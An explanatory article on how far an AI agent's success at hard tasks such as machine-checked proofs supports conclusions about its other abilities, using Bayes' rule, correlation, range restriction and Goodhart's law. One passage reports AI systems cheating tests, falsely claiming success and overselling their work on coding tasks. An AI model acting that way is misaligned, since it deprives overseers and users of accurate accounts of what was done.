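# Inferring an AI agent's other capabilities from its success on hard tasks

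## What is inferred, and from what

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. When an agent succeeds at a very hard task, people often conclude that it is good at other things too. They may reason that a system that can prove a deep theorem could also run a research project, or that one with a high score on a biology exam could help someone make a pathogen. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on how abilities are correlated in AI systems.

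In a typical case from September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for some 90 years. The agents took about 88 hours, and another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours converting the argument into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI presented the result as further evidence of a new period of AI progress. It had drawn a broader conclusion in May, when one of its models disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI (2026) argued then that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant fields has abilities that are also useful in biology, physics and medicine, and that form part of the path towards automated research.

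Announcements that an AI agent has proved a hard theorem conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the proof is correct. The second is that the agent could prove other theorems of comparable difficulty. The third is that the agent could do research, of which proving theorems is only a part.

### A checked output and a trusted agent

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in full detail. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof that passes is correct whether a person or a machine wrote it, so one can accept it without inferring anything about the agent.

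In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof, found in collaboration with Anthropic's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds, none of which concerns who or what wrote the code: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement and no other, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

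The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which set out the four grounds, warned that Lean code written by an AI is a reliable signal only after someone has run such tests. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reported that the kernel itself had bugs and that AI agents were very effective at finding them. As part of the remedy, Claude wrote a new checker and a proof that the checker is consistent, both under heavy human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so trusting the new checker does not require trusting Claude.

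Machine checking lets people use the work of an agent that they have no reason to trust. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, recommend it because language models are too unreliable for much mathematical research, and formal proof makes up for that. Their best agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All nine answers are sound, but a reader who saw only those nine would not know about the 344 failures. Judging how an agent will do on similar tasks requires its whole record, including the failures. OpenAI's large release of October 2026 contained results on 372 problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number that the model had attempted at about 4,000.

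A certificate can do even less to settle the claim about a different ability. Observers of the Riemann proof have disagreed sharply about that claim, and checking the code again would not resolve their disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that one can definitely test, including improving AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed instead that a gifted mathematician had guided the work for months, and concluded that current AI could not have done it alone.

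### The terms of the inference

The *source task* is the task someone has seen the agent succeed at, such as proving a theorem. The *target ability* is the unmeasured ability that people infer from that success, such as research skill. A *capability* is what a system can do when it is trying and has suitable prompts and tools. A single attempt can misrepresent it, because a system can fail due to a clumsy prompt or succeed by luck. Capability also depends on what counts as the system. The Navier–Stokes result came from thousands of communicating copies of a model, with a cached version of the internet, the means to run code, and people who redirected them along the way. One copy with an ordinary prompt might be capable of much less.

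*Correlation* measures how closely two abilities rise and fall together across a group, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall in perfect step, at -1 one falls in perfect step as the other rises, and at 0 there is no tendency either way. The group is called the *reference class*, and the same two abilities can have very different correlations in different groups. Across all the pupils of a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among the nine-year-olds alone, the correlation almost disappears.

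Size, meaning the number of adjustable parameters, affects language models' test scores somewhat as age affects pupils'. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that size predicts models' scores so strongly that the standard statistical methods of psychology tend to identify "abilities" in models that mostly just reflect size. Human populations have no close equivalent. A correlation across models of every size may therefore be weak evidence about two models of the same size, and a correlation found among people may not hold for models.

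The last two terms, crisp and fuzzy, describe the tasks themselves. The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished them in a 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats them as ends of a spectrum. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and competent judges may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The troublesome ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Yudkowsky's argument covers only crisp tasks, because it is limited to what one can definitely test. Research contains both kinds, often within one piece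 of work, since even writing the code for an experiment involves small decisions about what to measure and report.

### What a proof leaves out of research

In the Navier–Stokes project, people selected the problems, which were the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. When the agents unexpectedly solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, people judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. OpenAI's May announcement also left it to people to choose problems, interpret results and decide what to ask next. Anthropic (2026) concluded in a February research roundup that evaluators will need to test whether an AI can work out which problems are worth solving, as well as whether it can solve the ones it is given.

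Someone also has to frame the definitions. The Clay Mathematics Institute had published an official formulation of the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI gave some groups of agents the versions that would amount to a proof and others the versions that would amount to a disproof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Most research questions don't come with a precise statement, and finding the right concept can be most of the work.

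Another capability is judging evidence. A formal proof either passes or fails, whereas an experiment supports a conclusion to some degree and under some assumptions. Whole fields have misjudged how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light waves travelled through a medium until the 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give up the idea. Several findings are harder to weigh than one, because studies that share a method can share its errors, and ten such studies may provide little more evidence than two.

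Finally, a researcher has to know when they are wrong. When an agent works in Lean, the kernel rejects its faulty steps. Without such a checker, agents have a poor record. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay based on its author's experience of using AI systems, describes them overselling their work, playing down problems and claiming to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, so the figures matter less than the pattern that a strong solver can be a bad judge of its own solutions.

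A proof can also be correct without explaining anything. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

A proof is still relevant to judging research skill. An agent that solves an open problem has had to pick promising approaches, drop bad ones and perhaps invent intermediate concepts, all of which researchers do on a larger scale. The number theorist Arul Shankar, whom OpenAI quotes, took the geometry result as evidence that models can have original and ingenious ideas and carry them out. But someone else chose the agent's problem, and the problem had a clear standard of success. Whether an agent that is good at choosing approaches is also good at choosing problems is an empirical question.

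### Construct validity

Nobody can directly observe research skill, reasoning or mathematical ability. Psychologists call an unobservable attribute like these a construct. Since the work of Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, they have asked whether a test has *construct validity*, that is, whether it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. It defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the phenomenon of interest.

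A high benchmark score may not establish the capability inferred from it. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through grade-school word problems, and it scores a model by whether its answers exactly match the key. A high score shows that the model can match answers on those problems, but concluding that it can reason takes further evidence. AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

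Evidence of validity takes several forms. A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct, so proving a theorem clearly lacks content validity as a test of research skill. A test has *predictive validity* if its scores forecast later performance. It has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with scores on tests of different constructs. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered any evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness.

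*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmark labels against the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On capability tests, model rankings often agreed as closely between tests of different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between tests of the same concept. Models that rank high on one test therefore tend to rank high on the others, which may mean that one ability can be inferred from another, or equally that the tests do not measure separate abilities. The study provides no evidence about research skill, because it excluded tasks that need more than a single exchange and tasks that only a person can grade, which together include most of the fuzzy tasks.

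Validity also depends on who takes the test. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to using bar exams to test language models because lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The objection applies equally to human candidates, but the exam may still be informative about them if people who pass also tend to have a lawyer's other skills. That correlation would have to be established separately for machines.

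### Why people infer instead of testing

Measuring the target ability directly would avoid these difficulties, but it often costs too much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in a call for proposals that ran until April 2025 that many important capabilities are expensive and hard to evaluate reliably. It suggested that evaluators could use results from cheaper tests to decide when a costly one is worth running, and might eventually be able to predict its outcome. These evaluations matter because AI developers have promised to take measures such as pausing training or tightening security once their systems reach certain levels of capability. Open Philanthropy still preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of the general skills behind them, which is sensible wherever the specific test is possible.

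Testing an ability directly is sometimes too dangerous. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer cannot place a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers therefore use *proxy tasks*, which are easier or safer tasks that stand in for the real one. Some abilities have no usable test. For example, the worth of a research direction may take years to emerge, but people must decide now whether to rely on an agent's judgement of it.

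An inference from a source task to a target ability depends on three facts: how strongly the two are correlated and across which systems this was measured, what causes the correlation, and whether it holds for a new system at the extreme of capability. The cause could be a skill that both draw on, the size of the model, or developers' decision to train for both at once. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as significantly more capable than its GPT-6 Astra. Like that model, the systems whose successes impress people most will often be stronger than every system on which the correlation was measured.

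## How far one success should move belief

A success is evidence of a target ability only if agents that have the ability succeed more often than agents that lack it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. It starts from the probability one assigned before the success (the prior) and gives the probability one should assign afterwards (the posterior). The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

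posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the success is if the agent has the target ability than if it lacks it.

Suppose that 10% of agents have research ability, that agents with it prove a certain theorem 80% of the time, and that agents without it prove the theorem 5% of the time. Of 1,000 agents, 100 have the ability and 80 of them succeed, while 45 of the other 900 also succeed. A successful agent therefore has the ability with probability 80/125, or 64%. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio of 80/5 = 16 raises the odds that the agent has the ability from 1:9 to 16:9.

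If agents without research ability instead succeed 60% of the time, the 80 successes by able agents are mixed with 540 others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.33, and the posterior is 13%. The theorem and the able agents' success rate are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often agents without the ability succeed. Announcements of AI results seldom include that rate.

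The posterior also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the same likelihood ratio of 16 gives a posterior of only 14%. Failure should also change the estimate. In the example with the 5% rate, failing to prove the theorem would lower the probability from 10% to about 2%.

### How agents succeed without the ability

Training an agent narrowly on a hard task can make it more likely to succeed even if it lacks the target ability. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else.

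A success is weaker evidence of research ability when the agent made many attempts. Suppose that an agent with research ability has an 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, an agent without it has a 5% chance, and the prior probability that the agent has it is 10%. A success on a single attempt then raises that probability to 64%. If the agent instead makes ten independent attempts and has a checker that recognises a correct proof, it has a 40% chance of at least one success without research ability and is almost certain to succeed with it. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2.5, and the posterior from 64% to 22%. The same calculation applies to a developer that tries ten similar problems and announces only the one its agent solved. In practice, repeated attempts add less to the chance of success than this calculation implies, because copies of one model tend to fail together.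 On some problems, an agent without the right ability would fail however often it tried.

Models can also achieve unrealistic scores by memorising test questions that appeared in their training data, as Kearns notes. Removing those questions from the data may not be enough, because in several studies Kearns cites, paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. A model can therefore succeed at a task but be unable to do the same task when it is worded differently.

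A program can score well on some tests by using a shortcut that no person would take. The Divergent Association Task, a psychological test of creativity, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Its score is the average distance between the words in an embedding, a numerical map of word meanings. For *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple greedy algorithm that works directly on those distances. It scored 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Nobody would call the algorithm creative, so a high score from an unknown program is weak evidence of creativity, whatever it may show about a person. GPT-5.4, the best language model on the test, varied the words within each list but showed little variety between lists, using "quasar" in 39 of 40.

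### When ability is a matter of degree

Research ability comes in degrees, so a more realistic model gives every agent a score on the source task and a score on the target ability, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the reference class. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 2.3% of agents score 2 or higher on any one ability.

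Write ρ for the correlation between the two scores. If they are jointly normal, an agent that scores x on the source task has a target score with

mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²)

Lancaster University's *The Bivariate Normal Distribution* writes the target score as the correlation ρ times the source score, plus an independent remainder. The remainder has the same spread whatever the source score is, so a higher source score moves the prediction without making it more precise. Since ρ is below 1, the expected target score is always closer to the average than the source score was, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

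The textbook chapter *Joint Normal Distributions* supposes that students average 640 on a mathematics test and 610 on a reading test, with standard deviations of 80 and 70 and a correlation of 0.7. A student who scores 800 in mathematics is 2 standard deviations above average. The best prediction for that student's reading score is 708, which is 1.4 standard deviations above average, and actual scores vary around that prediction with a standard deviation of 50.

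An AI agent counts as having the target ability if its target score is at least 2. The table gives the chance that an agent with a source score of 2, 3 or 4 has that ability.

| Correlation ρ | Source score 2 | Source score 3 | Source score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.68 | 19% | 52% | 84% |
| 0.48 | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| 0.09 | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The top three correlations come from AI models' scores. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between Epoch AI's overall capability index and the benchmarks used to calculate it, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.48 between tasks after allowing for model size. The 0.09 is an assumed value for two almost unrelated abilities.

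In the entry for a correlation of 0.68 and a source score of 4, the expected target score is 0.68 × 4 = 2.72, with a standard deviation of 0.73. The threshold of 2 is almost one standard deviation below that, so the agent has an 84% chance of clearing it. With a source score of 2, the expected target score is only 1.36, and most agents fall short of the threshold. Even at a correlation of 0.9, an agent that scores exactly 2 on the source task probably scores a little under 2 on the target.

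Harder successes are stronger evidence because fewer agents without the target ability can achieve them, but difficulty adds little when the source and target abilities are weakly correlated. At a correlation of 0.68, moving from a source score of 2 to one of 4 raises the likelihood ratio from about 10 to about 220. At a correlation of 0.09, the same change raises it from 1.5 to a little over 2. Only about one agent in 30,000 scores above 4, but at the weaker correlation, proving a theorem that hard still leaves the chance that the agent has the target ability at 5%.

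When the correlation is unknown, as it often is, one should calculate the probability under each plausible correlation and average the results, rather than average the correlations first. Someone who thinks correlations of 0.68 and 0.09 are equally likely should put the chance at 44% after a source score of 4. Using the average correlation would give 31%, which is too low because most of the chance comes from the possibility that the two abilities are closely linked.

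All these figures assume that the relation between the scores remains a straight line at the extreme, which is a large assumption for a source score of 4. The best system in a sample of 100 typically scores about 2.5, so such a sample usually can't show whether the line continues beyond that. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. A formula relating its readings to storm damage might work well for years and then fail in the first hurricane. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this kind of failure to the difference between interpolating and extrapolating, and describes it as hard to anticipate because the change can be sharp. The figures in the right-hand column of the table are therefore less reliable than those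 in the left, though they concern the successes that people find most convincing.

### A narrow group of systems

A correlation can mislead even when it is calculated correctly and the relationship is linear, most often because it describes a wider or narrower group than the one in question. When everyone in a group has a similar source score, that score can explain only small differences in the target, while everything else that affects the target varies as much as it would in a wider group. The correlation is therefore lower, although nothing about the abilities has changed. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. They encountered it when they tested whether an entrance exam predicted performance but had results only for the people who had passed.

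If R is the correlation in the full group and u is the spread of source scores in the narrow group as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation in the narrow group is

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

With R = 0.79, Epoch AI's median for benchmarks of the same kind, halving the spread lowers the correlation to 0.395/0.729, or about 0.54. Cutting the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.31. The formula is usually used in the other direction, with u above 1, to estimate the correlation in a wider group. Revelle's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives it in that form, under the name Thorndike Case 2.

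The correction for range restriction requires a linear relation with an even spread around the line, and a group selected on the source score alone (Gross and Fleischman, *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*). Le and Schmidt (2006) report that selection is almost always indirect, meaning that it is based on some other quantity related to the score. This fits AI models well, since they usually get onto a leaderboard because they are recent, popular or from a large company. The 0.54 is therefore best taken as a rough guide.

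Selecting on several abilities together can reverse the correlation between them. Readers of the essay *Why the tails come apart* gave the example of a college whose students all have similar total scores on an entrance test. Students there who are stronger in mathematics tend to be weaker in verbal reasoning, although the two abilities go together in the whole population. Similarly, evaluators who study only models with about the same overall rating may find that models that are better at mathematics are worse at writing, but only because of how they chose the models.

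### A shared cause

Two scores can also correlate because a third quantity drives both, as age drives shoe size and vocabulary in schoolchildren. A *partial correlation* is the correlation left between two scores after a third quantity is held fixed. If r is the original correlation, and a and b are the correlations of the two scores with the third quantity, it equals

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

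If two scores correlate 0.66 with each other and each correlates 0.8 with model size, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. Dividing the remaining 0.02 by 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) gives a partial correlation of about 0.06, so among models of equal size, success on one task would be almost no evidence of success on the other. If each score correlated only 0.6 with size, the partial correlation would be 0.47. The 0.66 correlation alone therefore doesn't show how well one score predicts the other among models of equal size.

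Schapiro and colleagues found a case of this in another creativity test, the Remote Associates Test, which involves finding a word that goes with three others (for example, "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake"). Models that did well on it also did well on creative writing benchmarks, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for general capability. They concluded that in language models the test is effectively a proxy for general capability. They tested fewer than 70 models, so they could have missed a modest direct link, but the original correlation is not evidence of a specifically creative skill.

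Correlations between benchmark scores depend on what is held fixed, so that choice needs care. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks. Removing the effect of release date lowered the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. A separate analysis, which used the original scores without adjusting for date, removed the *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores on many tests. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average fell to −0.24. Krakauer took this as evidence of specialisation underneath the general factor, but most of the drop is arithmetic. The factor was close to an equal-weighted average of the five scores, and subtracting an average from the scores that make it up leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero. Five such remainders have an average correlation of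 about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The negative average is therefore uninformative, although the pattern of which pairs stayed positive may still tell us something.

Holding a cause fixed can also remove differences in capability. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) adjusted benchmark scores for release date and pointed out that the date is more than a source of noise. Later models have newer data and better training methods, so the adjustment removes some real progress. A partial correlation measures how two scores are related among models that are alike in a third quantity, so it is not a purer version of the original correlation.

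### Several successes of the same kind

Bayes' rule lets one multiply the likelihood ratios from several successes, such as proofs of five theorems, only when the successes are independent once one knows whether the agent has the target ability. Two such successes with a ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 16. If every agent that manages one also manages the other, the second adds no evidence and the ratio remains 4.

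The same holds for graded scores. Suppose that each of n tests correlates a with the target ability and b with every other test. The average of the n tests then correlates with the target at

a√n / √(1 + (n − 1)b)

Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. If tests correlate 0.68 with the target and 0.79 with each other, averaging two of them raises the correlation with the target from 0.68 to 0.72, and averaging five raises it to 0.75. However many tests one adds, the correlation never exceeds 0.68/√0.79, or about 0.77. Averaging removes the noise specific to each test, but not whatever the tests share with each other and not with the target. For example, if a model is especially good at problems with definite answers, its scores on all such problems will reflect that skill, so adding more of them won't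 average it out.

Success on several different kinds of task is more informative than repeated success on one kind. If five tests each correlated 0.68 with the target but only 0.5 with each other, their combined score would correlate 0.88 with the target. An evaluator judging research skill from indirect evidence would learn more from one proof, one well-designed experiment and one sound criticism of someone else's paper than from a long list of proofs.

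### Selecting and training on the score

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it to control something. This is now known as *Goodhart's law*. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional case, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal case, a score may be so extreme that the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal case, someone may intervene in a way that changes what causes the score. In the adversarial case, an agent with goals of its own may exploit the measure.

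The first of these explains why the top performer on one measure is rarely the top performer on another. Among 1,000 agents, the best source score will be about 3.2 on average. With a correlation of 0.68, the agent with that score has an expected target score of 2.2. The best target score among the 1,000 is also about 3.2, and it probably belongs to a different agent. *Why the tails come apart* attributes this gap to the small number of agents at the very top. For every agent that scores above 4 on the source task, roughly 40 score above 3. The few at the top are likely to be ordinary in whatever else the target ability requires, but some of the many slightly below them will be exceptional in that too. One reader's simulations suggested that the correlation must exceed about 0.95 before the same agent is more likely than not to come first on both.

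Someone 4 standard deviations above average on one measure is expected to be 2 above average on the other if the correlation between them is 0.5. The essay mistakenly gives 0.5 as the square of the correlation, which should be 0.25.

The table above still holds under this kind of selection. The formula already allows for regression to the mean, which *Embedded Agency* calls the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The mistake is expecting the winner to be as extraordinary at everything else as at the task it won.

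Training on the source task is more damaging, because it can change the relationship itself. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. If the teacher drills general test-taking technique, the students no longer differ in one of the skills that made their scores correlate, so the scores agree less than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run longer, but a system that learns to produce length for its own sake will write longer answers that are no better.

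Suppose, in the normal model, that an agent starts with a source score of 2 and its developer trains it on tasks just like the source task until it scores 4. If the training does nothing for the target ability, the chance that the target score reaches 2 is still 19%. An observer who knows only the final score and a correlation of 0.68 measured on other systems would estimate it at 84%. Both figures are in the table, but the one in the right-hand column doesn't apply here because the training raised the source score without improving the target ability.

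How badly the highest scores mislead also depends on the kind of error in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies occur between the measure and the true goal (the tails of the discrepancy). If they are common enough, pushing the measure further is useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harmful to it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are not independent.

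Leaked answers are a discrepancy of this sort, since they can raise a score from zero to perfect. Suppose 1% of agents have seen the answer to a problem and always solve it. If one in ten of the others can solve it without having seen the answer, about 9% of successes come from agents that had seen it. If only one in 1,000 can, the share is 91%. Here the harder success is the weaker evidence, the opposite of what the normal model predicts. An open problem has no published answer to leak, so this objection does not apply to a success on one, but the objections about search and narrow training still do.

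### Which correlation suits which question

Two abilities can correlate strongly in one group of models and weakly in another, so the right group to use depends on the question. The correlation across all models suits the question of where a new model falls among all AI systems when nothing else is known about it. Most of the variation among those systems is between older and newer or smaller and larger ones. If a new model does far better than last year's models on the source task, it has probably improved at much else too. The shared cause behind these improvements doesn't weaken the inference, because the new model has presumably benefited from it.

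A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know how strongly capabilities correlate among models of the same age. In Zhu's data, from a public leaderboard in July 2026, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Zhu concluded that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely on a factor that tracks release date, while comparing models released around the same time controls for that trend.

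The correlation and the standard deviations must also come from the same group. Suppose model A beats model B on the source task by one standard deviation of their contemporaries' scores, and that this standard deviation is half the one for all models. If the correlation across all models is 0.68, range restriction lowers it to 0.42 among contemporaries, and A has a 63% chance of also being better on the target ability. Combining the contemporaries' standard deviation with the all-models correlation would wrongly give 74%. If release date explained the whole relationship, as in the example where the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.06, the chance would be 52%.

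Neither correlation is enough to judge an agent whose developer trained it specifically for the source task. The right comparison would be with other agents trained that way, which may not exist yet. An evaluator therefore has to ask why the two abilities went together.

### One underlying ability or many

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations of why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. The "contingent" explanation is that models have many separate abilities, each of which takes unrelated work to improve, and scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to develop all of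 those abilities.

The two explanations can produce the same table of scores. Suppose every score is 0.825 times some common quantity, plus an independent remainder, so that any two scores have a correlation of 0.825², or 0.68. The common quantity is the model's underlying ability on the deep explanation, and the developer's budget, spread evenly over every skill, on the contingent one. Both produce the same correlations and therefore the same general factor. Testing more models on more benchmarks would not help distinguish the explanations as long as developers kept spreading their effort evenly.

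The two explanations lead to different predictions when training focuses on one task. The agent with a source score of 2 has an expected target score of 1.36. Its developer now trains it on the source task alone and raises the source score to 4. Under the deep explanation, this is possible only by raising the common ability, so the target score also rises by 2. The expected target score becomes 3.36, and the chance that the target score reaches 2 is 97%. Under the contingent explanation, the target score does not change, and the chance is still 19%. If half the gain carried over, the chance would be 69%.

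Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed general intelligence as the cause. Krakauer reviews two rival explanations. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, so two tests correlate to the extent that their samples overlap. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other develop. Neither requires a single underlying ability, but under both, training one skill would bring some benefit to others, which puts them between Epoch AI's two extremes. On Thomson's account, for instance, training on proofs would improve research to the extent that research uses the processes the training strengthened.

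AlphaGo fits the contingent explanation, but early large language models fit the deep one better, since training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them outperform specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI found a hint in its own data that models' abilities are uneven. After the general dimension, the next largest pattern in the scores separated models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The first group consisted of versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The pattern was only borderline significant, the models are now old, and Epoch AI did not consider it very strong evidence. It gave more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, because a developer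 would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one ability were enough for all of them. The spending is also inconclusive evidence, since the specialised training might itself generalise well.

A cleaner test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of an unusual skill, with no leaked answers, follow the general dimension. They should if the deep explanation is right, but not if the contingent one is, because nobody would have paid to train that skill. But outsiders, as Epoch AI acknowledges, do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which skills would be unusual for them. Experiments that train a model on one skill and measure the others avoid this problem, because the experimenter controls the training data.

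## The link in people and its extension to machines

The habit of inferring one ability from another comes from judging people, where it has a sound basis. Spearman found in 1904 that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated, and this has held up across populations and cultures. According to Krakauer, a general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores on a set of tests. For ten equally correlated tests, that implies a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.6 between any two of them. Someone 2 standard deviations above average on one test should therefore score roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations above average on another. The choice of tests matters little, since general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95.

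These figures relate scores on one test to scores on another. An employer wants to know whether an applicant who does well on a test will also do well in a job, which may last for years and has no answer key.

### Ability tests and job performance

For more than two decades, the standard figure for the correlation between general mental ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. The figure was based on hundreds of studies in which the US Employment Service had compared workers' scores on its aptitude tests with their supervisors' ratings. For jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation was 0.28. Ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlation, so Hunter divided it by the square root of the ratings' reliability (0.60) and got 0.36. He then raised this by 42%, to 0.51, to correct for range restriction, on the grounds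 that people already in a job vary less in ability than the people who apply for it.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues rejected the last step, Hunter's correction for range restriction, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Range restriction is severe when employers hire on the test itself. If they hire the top half of applicants, only 60% of the original spread in scores remains. But the employers in these studies had not seen the test scores and had hired on some other basis, such as an interview. The spread then shrinks only to the extent that the other basis correlates with the test. If that correlation is 0.5 or less and employers hire more than the top tenth of applicants, at least 90% of the spread remains. Hunter's correction would have required a correlation of at least 0.80. Sackett and colleagues therefore corrected only for noisy ratings,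 added European and British data, and arrived at 0.31.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the correlation still lower, at 0.22, in studies from this century. One proposed reason is that manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, while performance ratings now also cover teamwork and other things that depend less on ability.

Some psychologists reject the lower estimates. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the old corrections, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, by Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), argues for continued use of the tests. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett's team answered an earlier critique by saying that range restriction can matter in such studies, but only if employers had hired a small fraction of applicants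 and chosen them by something that correlated above 0.70 with the test. That would be surprising in the average study, so 0.31 seems the better estimate for the older data.

The dispute matters for what one can infer about an individual. Under the normal model, someone 2 standard deviations above average on the test has an 88% chance of being above average at the job if the correlation is 0.51, 74% if it is 0.31, and 67% if it is 0.22, compared with 50% if there is no correlation.

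Employers predict job performance better with measures that resemble the job. Sackett and colleagues estimate correlations of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which employers ask every applicant the same planned questions, and 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. These are averages, and the values vary a lot between workplaces. For structured interviews, the middle 80% run from 0.18 to 0.66.

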